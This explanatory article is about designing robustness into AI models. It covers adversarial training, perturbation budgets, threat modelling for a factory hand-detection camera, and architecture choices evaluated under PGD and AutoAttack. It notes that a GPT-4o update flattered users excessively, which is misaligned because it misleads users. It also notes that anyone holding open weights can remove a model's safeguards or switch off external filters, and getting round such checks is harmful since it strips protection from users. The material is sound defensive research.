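# Designing safeguards and robustness into AI models: architecture, optimiser, hyperparameters and their justification

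## What it means to build a safeguard into a model

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure sets them by comparing the model's answers on many examples with the right answers and adjusting the weights to reduce the errors. The developer then builds the trained model into a larger system, such as a car or a hospital's X-ray software. There it will receive inputs unlike those in its training data, because a lens gets dirty, the hospital buys a new scanner, or someone deliberately tries to make the model fail. A model is robust to the extent that its answers stay right on such inputs.

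A built-in safeguard is a protection that is part of the model or of its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such protections as "baked into the model parameters" (the model's weights) and treats checks around the model as a second line of defence. A rough way to tell the two apart is to copy the model to another computer and run it there with nothing around it. Whatever protection remains is built in. The image classifiers that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained on deliberately altered pictures pass this test because their resistance to such alterations is in the weights.

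An external filter is a separate program that screens a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a language model that classifies text for this purpose. The developer gives it a written policy and a message, and it returns a verdict on whether the message falls under the policy, along with its reasoning. The developer can then block the message or let it through.

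Monitoring in operation follows a system over time and raises an alarm when something changes. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three statistical detectors on chest X-rays, including images from the period when COVID-19 emerged, and found that watching the model's performance alone was a poor way to notice that the inputs had changed. Changed inputs also do not always lead to worse answers. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) shifted the internal values of two X-ray classifiers in a way that left the outputs the same. A monitor on the internal values raised the alarm in all six trials, while a monitor on the outputs never did.

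The boundaries between types of safeguard are not always clear. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer institute IAIS, sorts protective measures by where they apply: the data, the AI component (the model with its pre- and post-processing), the software and hardware around it, and operation. In one of its examples, a system estimates a pedestrian's speed at 35 km/h, a check catches the implausible figure, and a redundant unit verifies it. The catalogue classes this under operation, though it acts on a single output as a filter does. The German specification VDE SPEC 90012 uses a coarser division, between robustness by design and robustness in operation.

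### Where the decisions fall in a training run

The first choice is the architecture, which consists of the model's layers, their sizes and how they connect. It determines which functions the weights can express, so a developer can use it to rule out some behaviour in advance, for instance by limiting how much the output can change for a given change in the input (a Lipschitz limit).

Then the developer picks a loss function, a formula that turns the gap between the model's answer and the right answer into a number for training to reduce. Changing this one line of the design can protect the model against bad training data. *Engineering Trustworthy AI* (Pfau and Jung, 2025) gives the example of a model that can only output a single constant. If the loss is the squared error, training will settle on the mean of the training values, which one absurd value can shift by any amount. The Huber loss,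 which grows more slowly for large errors, moves the answer towards the median, which can withstand the corruption of almost half the data.

The optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts the weights. The basic one is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The settings that the developer chooses for it, and that training does not learn from the data, are hyperparameters. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, write the whole update in a form that shows four of them at once:

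$$g_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda\theta_t$$

$$v_t = g_t + \mu v_{t-1}$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta v_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights at step $t$, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's answer to example $x_i$, $y_i$ is the right answer and $L$ is the loss. The gradient, written $\nabla_\theta$, is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, so SGD steps in the opposite direction.

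The batch size $B$ is the number of randomly drawn examples in each average. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the true gradient, and the noise falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{B}$. The weight decay $\lambda$ pulls every weight towards zero. If the gradient from the data were zero, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, without momentum, would shrink every weight to about 61% of its size over 10,000 steps. The momentum $\mu$ carries over part of the previous step. With $\mu = 0.9$, a constant gradient eventually produces steps ten times as large as it would without momentum. The learning rate $\eta$ scales the result, including the decay term, so a developer who halves it also halves the pull towards zero per step, perhaps without meaning to.

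The last decision is when to stop training. Training passes over the data many times, and the developer can keep the weights from any point. Poretschkin and colleagues recommend using a validation set, made up of examples held out from training, to choose between stopping points or hyperparameter settings. The final test needs a separate set because the developer has already fitted those choices to the validation data.

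### Noise, shift and attack

Noise is random disturbance of individual inputs, such as grain in a camera image or crackling on a telephone line. It arises independently of the model's weaknesses, but some of it will still cause harm. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that fails to detect pedestrians because of image noise.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use. It can occur even when every input is clear. Badea and colleagues took two public X-ray classifiers, each trained on one large American collection, and ran them on 22,433 test images from a third. Neither reached the modest target set beforehand, an average score of 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of sick above healthy. The collections also assigned their labels differently, which may explain part of the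 shortfall, but that distinction matters little to a hospital that buys such a model.

In a deliberate attack, someone searches for the change to an input that does the most damage within some limit. The changed input is called an adversarial example. For image classifiers, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Random noise involves no such search, and a model small enough to work through by hand shows how much damage the search adds.

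### A linear example

Suppose a classifier has three inputs with weights (2, −1, 1). It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score, and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. For one set of inputs, the score is 0.5.

Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most $e$. The best attack lowers the first and third inputs by $e$ and raises the second by $e$, which reduces the score by $2e + e + e = 4e$. The decision can therefore flip once $4e$ exceeds 0.5, which happens when $e$ exceeds 0.125. In general, the largest possible fall in the score is $e$ times the sum of the absolute weights.

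If random noise replaces the attacker and moves each input up or down by exactly $e$, there are eight equally likely combinations of moves. At $e = 0.15$, only the attacker's combination brings the score below zero, so the noise flips the decision one time in eight, while the attacker flips it every time.

If all $n$ weights have the same size, the worst-case change grows in proportion to $n$, while the typical random change grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so an attacker can cause a change about 55 times as large as the typical random one. A model can therefore withstand heavy noise and still fail under a small attack, and a developer can learn very little about its resistance to attacks by testing it with noise.

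The answer also depends on how one measures the size of a change. The limit above applied to each input separately (the maximum norm, written $\ell_\infty$). If the limit instead applies to the straight-line length of the whole change (the Euclidean or $\ell_2$ norm), the attacker's best change is proportional to the weights, and the shortest change that reaches the boundary has length $0.5/\sqrt{2^2+1^2+1^2} = 0.5/\sqrt{6}$, or about 0.204. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, defines the pointwise robustness of a classifier at an input as the smallest size of change at which the decision stops being safe. For this input, that size is 0.125 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and about 0.204 in the $\ell_2$ norm, so a robustness figure can't be interpreted without knowing its norm.

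Robustness depends on the score relative to the size of the weights, so a higher score does not necessarily help. Doubling all the weights and the constant raises the score to 1, but an attacker can then move it by $8e$, so the threshold stays at 0.125.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the min-max problem

Clean accuracy is the share of undisturbed test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under a stated attack or corruption. If "yes" is the right answer for the input in the linear example, that input counts towards clean accuracy and robust accuracy at $e = 0.1$, but not towards robust accuracy at $e = 0.15$. Robust accuracy under attack is always measured for a particular attack and a perturbation budget, which is the largest change the test allows. A better attack may find failures that the first one missed, so the measured figure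 is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy at that budget.

Clean accuracy is a poor measure of robustness. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) compared networks trained with three different weight decays. All three reached the same clean accuracy, but the network with the largest weight decay, 0.0005, was the most robust.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after an attacker has done the worst the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

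$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part of the formula is the attack, which finds the change $\delta$ within the allowed set $S$ that most increases the loss for given weights. The outer part is the training, which finds weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data distribution $D$. If the loss stays low for every change in $S$, no attack within $S$ can succeed. This guarantee does not cover changes outside $S$.

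For a linear model, the inner problem needs no search because the worst change follows from the signs of the weights. Pfau and Jung describe a version that uses absolute error as the loss and limits the total change to each feature across the data set. Training against the worst case is then equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, the same sum that gave 4 above. The penalty favours small weights, and training no longer has to model an attacker.

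No such shortcut exists for deep networks. Researchers usually approximate the inner problem with projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the budget, changes every input value by a small fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss, moves any value that has left the budget back inside it, and repeats. With ten repetitions, each training step needs eleven gradient computations instead of the usual one. Zimmer and Karame therefore describe the method as computationally demanding, though they also call it the gold standard among training-time defences. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around single images and always ended at similar losses, which is good evidence, though not proof, that attacks using gradients will not do much better.

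On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) later showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* how much such a figure depends on when training stops. They repeated the training with a budget of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on the training examples kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, with a budget of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. The peaks are somewhat too high because Rice and colleagues selected them using the test data, but that can't explain gaps of 8 and 23 points. The gaps come from the choice of when to stop training, which many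 developers would hardly consider a design decision.

### Why build protection in, and why keep it outside

The best argument for building a safeguard into a model is that it stays with the model when someone else runs it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who holds a model's weights can trivially switch off an external filter, so a filter on a publicly downloadable model protects only the users who choose to keep it. Even where the developer controls the whole system, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that a filter leaves the model's underlying behaviour unchanged, so nothing further stops an input that gets past the filter. Adversarial training also takes a lot of compute up front but adds none to each answer afterwards.

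A built-in safeguard travels with the model, but it can still be removed. According to Casper and colleagues, further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and people have already modified thousands of downloadable language models to do this. Building a safeguard into a model makes it harder to remove, which may be the most a developer can hope for when the weights are open.

The argument for putting protection outside the main model is that an operator can respond to a new kind of abuse by changing the filter and leaving the model alone. How easy that is depends on the filter. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes ordinary moderation classifiers as modular and easy to update, but also as limited by fixed categories and finite labelled data. OpenAI notes that a change of policy means retraining such a classifier.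 OpenAI's newer tool takes the policy as text each time it is used, so a developer can revise the policy by editing a document. However, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate, and in some of OpenAI's launches this kind of safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing.

Operators of a closed model can also withdraw a bad version. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and the company went back to the previous version. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, which it released for download. Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads of that model a month.

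The two kinds of protection fail in different ways, and OpenAI, like other large developers, uses both. They also differ in how much the developer must decide in advance. A developer can start with a crude filter and improve it in service, but editing a setting will not make a network trained against changes of 8/255 withstand changes of 16/255. The developer has to choose the set $S$ before training begins, and correcting a wrong choice requires another training run.

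## Deciding what the model must withstand

Developers should choose the changes a model trains against based on how the finished system could hurt someone or fail at its job. If they don't work out these harms and failures first, the design can go wrong. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) lists a badly chosen architecture among the risks of AI projects and gives missing or wrong requirements as a possible cause.

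Germany's standards institute, DIN, has published an order of work for this. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), better known by its number, DIN SPEC 92001-2, has five steps:

1. Set the scope, context and criteria, including general requirements for the organisation's AI risks.
2. Write the threat model, a statement of who or what may disturb the input, what they know and how much they can change.
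3. Estimate how likely each disturbance is and how much harm it would do.
4. Measure the model's robustness.
5. Choose measures to reduce the risk.

The specification goes through the steps twice, once for deliberate attacks and once for natural disturbances such as noise. According to DIN's *Robust AI*, a summary of the specification, the measurements in step 4 should guide which safeguards are chosen in step 5. A developer therefore needs to measure a plain baseline model before deciding which safeguards to build in.

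### A camera on a packaging machine

Suppose a factory machine presses cartons shut between heated jaws. The cartons arrive on a belt, and about 20 times a shift a worker reaches in to straighten one. An adjustable metal guard covers the jaws, and the machine's maker wants to replace it with a camera. The camera is mounted above the guarded zone, which is the last 50 cm of belt before the jaws, and takes 50 pictures a second. A classifier labels each picture "hand" or "clear", and the controller stops the machine at the first "hand". All figures for this machine, here and below, are illustrative.

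The first task is to describe the conditions of use. Poretschkin and colleagues call the inputs a system should process correctly its application domain, and want developers to distinguish it from similar uses the system is not meant for. For the packaging machine, the domain includes bare and gloved hands, every skin colour, tattoos, two workers reaching in at once, and afternoon sunlight from a window. It also includes every carton design the factory uses, one of which may well show a hand. Using the same model on a different machine would be outside the domain.

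The next task is to list the ways a wrong output does harm. If the system misses a hand, the machine can crush or burn it. A false stop interrupts production, and frequent false stops give workers a reason to switch the system off, which can also lead to injuries. Poretschkin and colleagues rate the need for protection by the worst damage that wrong outputs can do if no person corrects them. The rating is "high" if someone could be injured. For reliability they don't allow a rating of "low", since a system whose errors did no damage could just as well give random answers.

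A common way to rank harms is to multiply a likelihood score by an impact score. The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) uses scales from 1 to 5. This is fine for sorting a long list, but too coarse for a safety function. The lowest likelihood score covers everything below 5%, so a 4% chance and a one-in-a-million chance both score 1. A catastrophic event with a likelihood score of 1 also gets the same overall score, 5, as a negligible event that is almost certain. The developer therefore needs actual rates for the packaging machine.

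### Dirt, light and impatient workers

For natural disturbances, a developer can start from work on car cameras. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) sorts what can go wrong with a camera into five groups: differences between individual units, ageing, wear and dirt from use, the environment, and interaction with other equipment. Each factor has a few levels. A lens scratch, for instance, can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. Experts then note which factors occur together, so that the developer can drop impossible combinations. This reduces the combinations of the six factors in the "use" group from 144 to 108.

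The five groups have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations, and combining the groups would give about 80 million. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave picking the most critical ones to future work. Their position paper uses made-up expert input, so it doesn't show that the method finds hazards that an experienced engineer would miss. They also leave out faults that only slow the camera down or lose pictures, because these don't change what a picture shows. On a machine that has to stop in a fraction of a second, a lost picture is a hazard and should be on the list.

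Their table of factors has a single yes-or-no entry for malicious attacks, which is too little detail to design a defence. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge of the system. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) also considers whether the attacker can choose the starting input or must alter a given one, and who moves first. If the attacker moves first, the defender has the advantage of being able to train on examples of the attack.

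The most likely attacker on the packaging machine is a worker who wants to clear a jam without stopping production. This worker has never seen the model's weights but can test the system all day by putting a hand in and watching whether the machine stops, which amounts to a query attack. The worker can wear gloves the colour of the cartons or put tape over the lens, and does not need to keep these changes small or hidden.

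### A budget copied from a benchmark

A perturbation budget taken from the research literature, such as the 8/255 per colour value common for CIFAR-10, is not a substitute for this analysis. Gilmer and colleagues argued that most papers on defences against adversarial examples studied toy games unrelated to any specific security concern. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, describes attacks within such a budget as tools for basic research, not models of real security problems.

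If the light at the packaging machine fades and a colour value falls from 200 to 100, the change is more than 12 times the budget of 8 steps. A speck of dirt can change a value by even more, though only in part of the picture. A model that withstands every change of 8/255 is therefore not guaranteed to withstand either hazard. To change every colour value by 8 steps, an attacker would need access to the signal between camera and model, and with that access could send an old picture of an empty belt instead. The sensible protection against such an attacker is to secure the connection.

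Small-budget attacks are still useful in testing. NIST gives worst-case testing as the main reason to study attackers with full knowledge of a model, and Poretschkin and colleagues regard adversarial examples as signs of weaknesses that matter beyond attacks. A developer can use these attacks to compare two designs, but a good result is not evidence that a model can withstand dirt or dim light.

### From hazards to numbers

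The requirements for the model have to follow from those for the whole machine. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes this step as analysing how each component could contribute to a hazard. Here the system requirement is that no hand reaches the jaws while they move. A hand moving at 2 metres a second crosses the 50 cm zone in 250 ms. If the machine needs 100 ms to stop and the electronics need 50 ms, 100 ms remain for taking pictures and classifying them. A miss is therefore any hand that the model does not classify as "hand" within 100 ms of it entering the zone.

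Shahbeigi and colleagues recommend writing each requirement as a level of performance together with the conditions in which it must hold. If a requirement says only that the model must be "robust to dirt", no test can show that the model has failed to meet it. Poretschkin and colleagues add an application boundary, the level of disturbance up to which the model should still answer correctly. Developers work on the model's robustness within this boundary, and beyond it they aim to detect the bad input and keep the model from acting on it. Their catalogue treats these as two separate risk areas within reliability, alongside errors on ordinary inputs, poor estimates of uncertainty, and changes over time. DIN's newer specification, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), has almost the same list but leaves out changes over time.

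With a boundary at dirt over 10% of the picture and at light between 200 and 1,000 lux (a unit of illumination), the illustrative requirements look like this:

| Condition | Illustrative requirement | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|
| Clean lens, usual light (500 lux) | At most 1 miss in 1,000 hand entries | Model |
| No hand in the zone | At most 1 false stop per eight-hour shift | Model and controller |
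| Dirt over up to 10% of the picture | At most 2 misses in 1,000 | Model |
| Light between 200 and 1,000 lux | At most 2 misses in 1,000 | Model |
| More dirt, or light outside that range | Machine stops | Separate lens and light checks |
| No new picture for 60 ms | Machine stops | Controller |
| Start of each shift | Operator cleans the lens and shows both hands; machine starts only if the system detects them | Operator and controller |

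The limit of 2 misses in 1,000 also applies when dirt and poor light occur together. The law may add further requirements.

The limit on false stops is stricter than it looks. The camera takes 1.44 million pictures in a shift, so a model that is right on 99.9% of pictures without a hand would be wrong about 1,440 times, or once every 20 seconds if the errors were evenly spread. The controller could wait for several "hand" answers before stopping, but waiting would use up part of the 100 ms.

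The limits also determine how much testing the developer must do. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 independent hand entries with no misses. A limit of 1 in a million would require about 3 million, so a developer who sets that limit will probably never be able to show that the model meets it.

### What a metal guard does better

Workers reach into the zone 18,000 times a year, at 20 entries a shift, three shifts a day and 300 working days. A model that just meets the limit of 1 miss in 1,000 would miss 18 hands a year. If the camera had replaced the guard, each of those hands could reach moving jaws. If the maker required a lower miss rate, it would soon be too low to test. The guard avoids this problem because dirt and dim light don't affect it.

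Germany's accident insurer for the wood and metal trades counted 177 accidents on table-type circular saws between 2014 and 2017. The saws had blade guards, but users often adjusted them badly. A manufacturer developed a camera system that recognises hands and lowers the blade below the table within a fraction of a second. IFA (2024), the German accident insurers' research institute, tested the system with different skin colours, dirty and tattooed skin, changing light and many hand positions, and it passed. IFA still classed it as an assistance system and not a protective device, so the blade guard had to stay. A protective device would need proof that it recognises all hands in every work situation, and nobody can give that proof for a machine-learning system.

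The packaging machine should therefore keep its guard, with the camera as a second layer for when someone has set the guard too high. The guard will be the only protection on the 18 occasions a year when the model misses. The camera still adds protection, since the saw accidents show that guards fail too. Fail-safe design covers how the two layers should work together and how sure the model must be before the machine keeps running.

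Assigning work to the surrounding system can also help where the model has a blind spot. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a device whose camera cannot see glass, so it uses pressure sensors to stop when it bumps into something. They want developers to provide a fallback for every kind of fault that the surrounding system should catch, in case the detection fails. Tasks for the operator need the most caution. Cleaning the lens is a reasonable one, but people forget, and the start-up test in the table (which the saw also has) catches some of those lapses.

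### Setting priorities before the results are in

Requirements can conflict. According to NIST, a model optimised for robustness against attacks may be less accurate on ordinary inputs, and in most cases there is no mathematically best compromise. A developer can discard any design that another design beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. The remaining designs form the Pareto front, and choosing among them means deciding which measure matters more. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt et al., 2024) argues that this decision should depend on the purpose of the application, not on the technology.

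Robustness also conflicts with privacy. The best training pictures for the packaging machine come from the factory itself, but they show identifiable workers, some with tattoos, and record who reached into the machine and when. Recording only the zone, with volunteers, reduces the problem but makes the pictures less varied.

The amount of computation a network needs matters on the machine as well as in training. Suppose the first picture arrives 20 ms after the hand enters. A network that needs 20 ms per picture can then classify four pictures before the deadline, while a larger one that needs 60 ms can classify only one, so the larger network has to be much better on a single picture to be worth using. Storing the weights with fewer digits (quantisation) reduces the computation needed to run a network, but NIST warns that it weakens resistance to attacks. The developer should therefore test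 the compressed version that will run on the machine.

These conflicts should be settled before anyone sees test results. In the British toolkit, organisations set their risk appetite, or how much risk they are willing to accept, before they plan any measures. For the packaging machine, a written rule could require a design to meet first every limit on misses and then the limit on false stops, with cost used only to choose among designs that pass both.

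Suppose design A then misses 0.5 hands in 1,000 with a clean lens and 3 with a dirty one, while design B misses 0.9 and 1.8. Under the rule, A fails and B passes. Without it, a team that has spent months on A could argue that the lens is seldom dirty and that A is better most of the time. Poretschkin and colleagues accept some unmet requirements if the developer can plausibly show that trade-offs make them unavoidable, but it is easy to construct such an argument after seeing the results. The team may be right about the lens, but because the limits are already in writing, it has to ask for a change to the requirement and give its reasons.

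## Choosing an architecture for robustness

Architecture affects robustness, but much less than the kind of training does. *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) trained a small image classifier, NSGA-Net, in two ways on CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 made the model misclassify every image it had classified correctly before the attack. After adversarial training, the model still classified 51% of such images correctly. Following the best-supported rules about architecture usually adds another 1 to 9 percentage points.

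A developer should choose the training method first and compare architectures under it, because a design rule found under one kind of training can fail under another.

Most of the evidence comes from convolutional neural networks (CNNs). Each layer of a CNN slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the picture, and each filter produces one output map, or channel. A residual network (ResNet) groups its layers into blocks, and each block adds its output to its input. Blocks that work at the same resolution form a stage, and the resolution halves from one stage to the next. A stage's depth is its number of blocks, and its width is its number of channels.

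### Depth, width and the last stage under adversarial training

A larger network can fit more complicated patterns, which adversarial training needs because the network has to get the altered pictures right as well. But size can also make a network more sensitive. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, derive an upper limit on the expected Lipschitz constant of a network with random weights:

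$$L \le \prod_{j=1}^{n}\left(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\right)\sigma_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the width of layer $j$ and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of its weights. If every layer has width 100 and $\sigma_j$ is 0.05, each factor is (10 + 10) × 0.05 = 1, so the limit is 1 at any depth. Doubling the widths raises each factor to 1.41 and the limit over ten layers to 32. The real constant may be far below the limit, and developers usually give wider layers smaller starting weights, which cancels the effect at the start of training. The formula is therefore a reason to worry about size, but developers can't use it to decide how large a network should be.

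Huang and colleagues took a standard wide ResNet with three stages of five blocks and tried 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 blocks in each stage. They trained all 125 versions adversarially on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20-step PGD at 8/255. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters (weights) were less robust than some with 20 million. Among networks of about 20 million parameters, robustness varied by about 6 points depending only on how the blocks were arranged. The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The most robust network, with 9, 7 and 1 blocks, had half the parameters of the standard network, which ranked 45th.

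Narrowing the last stage to 40% of its width worked about as well as the best arrangement and needed only 17 million parameters. Without that stage, the network scored 2 points lower than the standard one. In measurements by Huang and colleagues, narrowing the last stage made the whole network less sensitive, while narrowing the first stage reduced only that stage's sensitivity. They suspect the last stage matters more because it is closest to the output.

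Their comparison of two networks with 66 and 68 million parameters gives a fairer figure than the best of 125 results. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, the network with the smaller last stage was 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10, depending on the training method. Training with 500,000 extra images helped far more, raising the standard network's accuracy from at most 52% to 61%.

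In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet and kept almost all of them at about 26 million parameters, the size of the widely used ResNet-50. To make this feasible, they used fast adversarial training with a single-step attack. ResNet-50 has 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks in its four stages. Changing this to 5, 8, 13 and 1, without changing the total size, raised accuracy against ten-step PGD at 4/255 from 30.4% to 33.3%. Deeper and narrower networks did better up to a point, beyond which training led to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the single-step attack used in training but loses most of its resistance to stronger ones.

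The same researchers turned this into a rule of thumb in *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023). They divide each stage's width by its depth and average the ratios for all stages except the last. For ResNet-50, the ratios are 64/3, 128/4 and 256/6, which average 32. In a random sample of networks with three to six stages, the most robust had averages between 7.5 and 13.5. Their redesigned ResNet-50 has ratios of 36/5, 72/8 and 140/13, which average about 9.

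### The first layers and the activation function

The first layers of an image network, called the stem, shrink the picture before the main stages begin. ResNet-50 halves the resolution twice in its stem. Many transformers and some newer CNNs instead cut the picture into separate patches and process each one as a unit.

In *Robust Principles*, delaying the second halving of resolution until the first stage raised PGD accuracy from 30.6% to 33.1%, while non-overlapping 4 × 4 patches reached only 31.7%. Making the patches overlap by moving the window 3, 2 or 1 pixels at a time instead of 4 raised accuracy step by step to 33.2%. The paper credits the overlap and the gentler early downsampling. Widening the stem from 64 to 96 channels raised accuracy by 1.5 points and added only about 10,000 parameters.

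The activation function is a simple curve that the network applies to each value between layers. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and has a sharp corner there. SiLU, defined as $x/(1+e^{-x})$, rounds off the corner. In adversarial training, a smooth curve gives more useful gradients for finding the attack and for updating the weights. Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised ResNet-50 from 30.6% to 34.1% without adding parameters. Versions of SiLU with extra learned parameters did worse on ImageNet, although they had helped some networks on CIFAR-10.

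More smoothing isn't always better. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the activation function's largest second derivative, which measures how sharply its curve bends, and found that robustness under AutoAttack peaked when this value was between 4 and 10. They argue that too little bend limits what the network can express, while too much makes the loss change abruptly as the weights change, which tends to go with poor results on new images.

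Yu and colleagues tested the curve $x/(1+e^{-\alpha x})$, whose largest second derivative is $\alpha/2$. SiLU has $\alpha = 1$, which gives 0.5, well below the best range of 4 to 10 ($\alpha$ between 8 and 20). The pattern appeared in two networks, three forms of adversarial training and two CIFAR data sets. However, they trained each setting only once and did not test ImageNet. SiLU is the safer default for large images, and a version with a larger $\alpha$ is easy to try.

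### How much the rules add together

*Robust Principles* applied its changes to ResNet-50 one after another, at nearly constant size. One of them was the squeeze-and-excitation block, a small sub-network that strengthens or weakens each channel according to the average values of all the channels. The accuracies below are for ImageNet after fast adversarial training:

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at 4/255 |
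|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.7 million | 56.1% | 30.6% |
| + new depths and widths | 25.8 million | 57.9% | 33.9% |
| + new stem | 25.9 million | 58.0% | 34.9% |
| + squeeze-and-excitation | 26.2 million | 60.2% | 36.4% |
| + SiLU | 26.2 million | 62.0% | 39.7% |

Across three training runs of each version, the standard deviations in the last column were at most 0.31 points, while the smallest gain was 1.0, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains. With full adversarial training, the redesign raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.0% to 44.1%. It raised a larger network's accuracy from 42.0% to 48.9%, even though it reduced the network from 127 to 104 million parameters.

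The redesign raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points. For the largest network tested there, training on 50 million generated images raised accuracy from 50.2% to 70.7%, and the redesign then added 0.4 points. A developer with little data will probably gain more from additional images than from adjusting the network's shape.

The difference between the data sets also explains some contradictions in the literature. Earlier work on CIFAR-10 found that squeeze-and-excitation reduced robustness. The blocks in that work compressed the channels by a factor of 16, while *Robust Principles* used 4. In a sweep of this factor, robustness fell as compression increased, and above 32 the network did worse than one without the blocks.

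### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation makes deep networks much easier to train by rescaling each channel so that its values across a batch have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After deployment, when images may arrive one at a time, the network instead rescales with averages stored during training.

Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, argue that these stored averages are a weakness because an attack shifts the values inside the network, so the averages no longer match them. In a ResNet given ordinary training on CIFAR-10, they replaced the stored averages with those of the attacked batch. Accuracy under PGD at about 5/255 rose from 23% to 47%, while clean accuracy fell from 92% to 87%. The test favours the defender because the attack altered every picture in the batch, so the new averages reflected it. A camera that classifies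 one picture at a time has no such batch from which to calculate new averages.

Normalisation can also reduce robustness. It divides values by their typical size, so it enlarges faint signals as well as shrinking strong ones. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network's sensitivity to its input can therefore grow exponentially with depth, even if no layer's weights can stretch their input. In the paper's experiments on three small image datasets, noise that added patterns missing from the original image did much more harm than equally strong noise made from patterns already there.

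The proof uses specially chosen weights and the statistics of the current batch, so it doesn't explain the problem with stored averages or show that trained networks come near the worst case. But it means a developer who limits each layer's sensitivity to get a guarantee must include the normalisation layers in the calculation.

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that networks without normalisation were more robust but noticeably less accurate on the test set and harder to train. Under adversarial training, *RobArch* found that removing only the first of the three normalisation layers in each block raised PGD accuracy from 30.4% to 31.6%, while removing a second brought no further benefit. Replacing batch normalisation with instance normalisation, which rescales each image separately, reduced PGD accuracy to 8.5%.

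### Convolutional networks, transformers and scale

A vision transformer divides a picture into patches. Each layer then combines information from all the patches through attention, which uses weights computed from the patches themselves. According to the review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), early claims that transformers were more robust than CNNs relied on unfair comparisons between large, heavily pre-trained transformers and smaller CNNs. Under matched conditions, CNNs were at least as robust to PGD attacks. The studies summarised in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) also found that transformers had no inherent advantage under attack.

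*RobArch* lists results on ImageNet after adversarial training, under AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Network | Type | Parameters | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 26 million | 35.0% |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 22 million | 35.5% |
| XCiT-S12 | Transformer | 26 million | 41.8% |
| RobArch-S | CNN | 26 million | 44.1% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 88 million | 38.6% |
| XCiT-L12 | Transformer | 104 million | 47.6% |
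| RobArch-L | CNN | 104 million | 48.9% |

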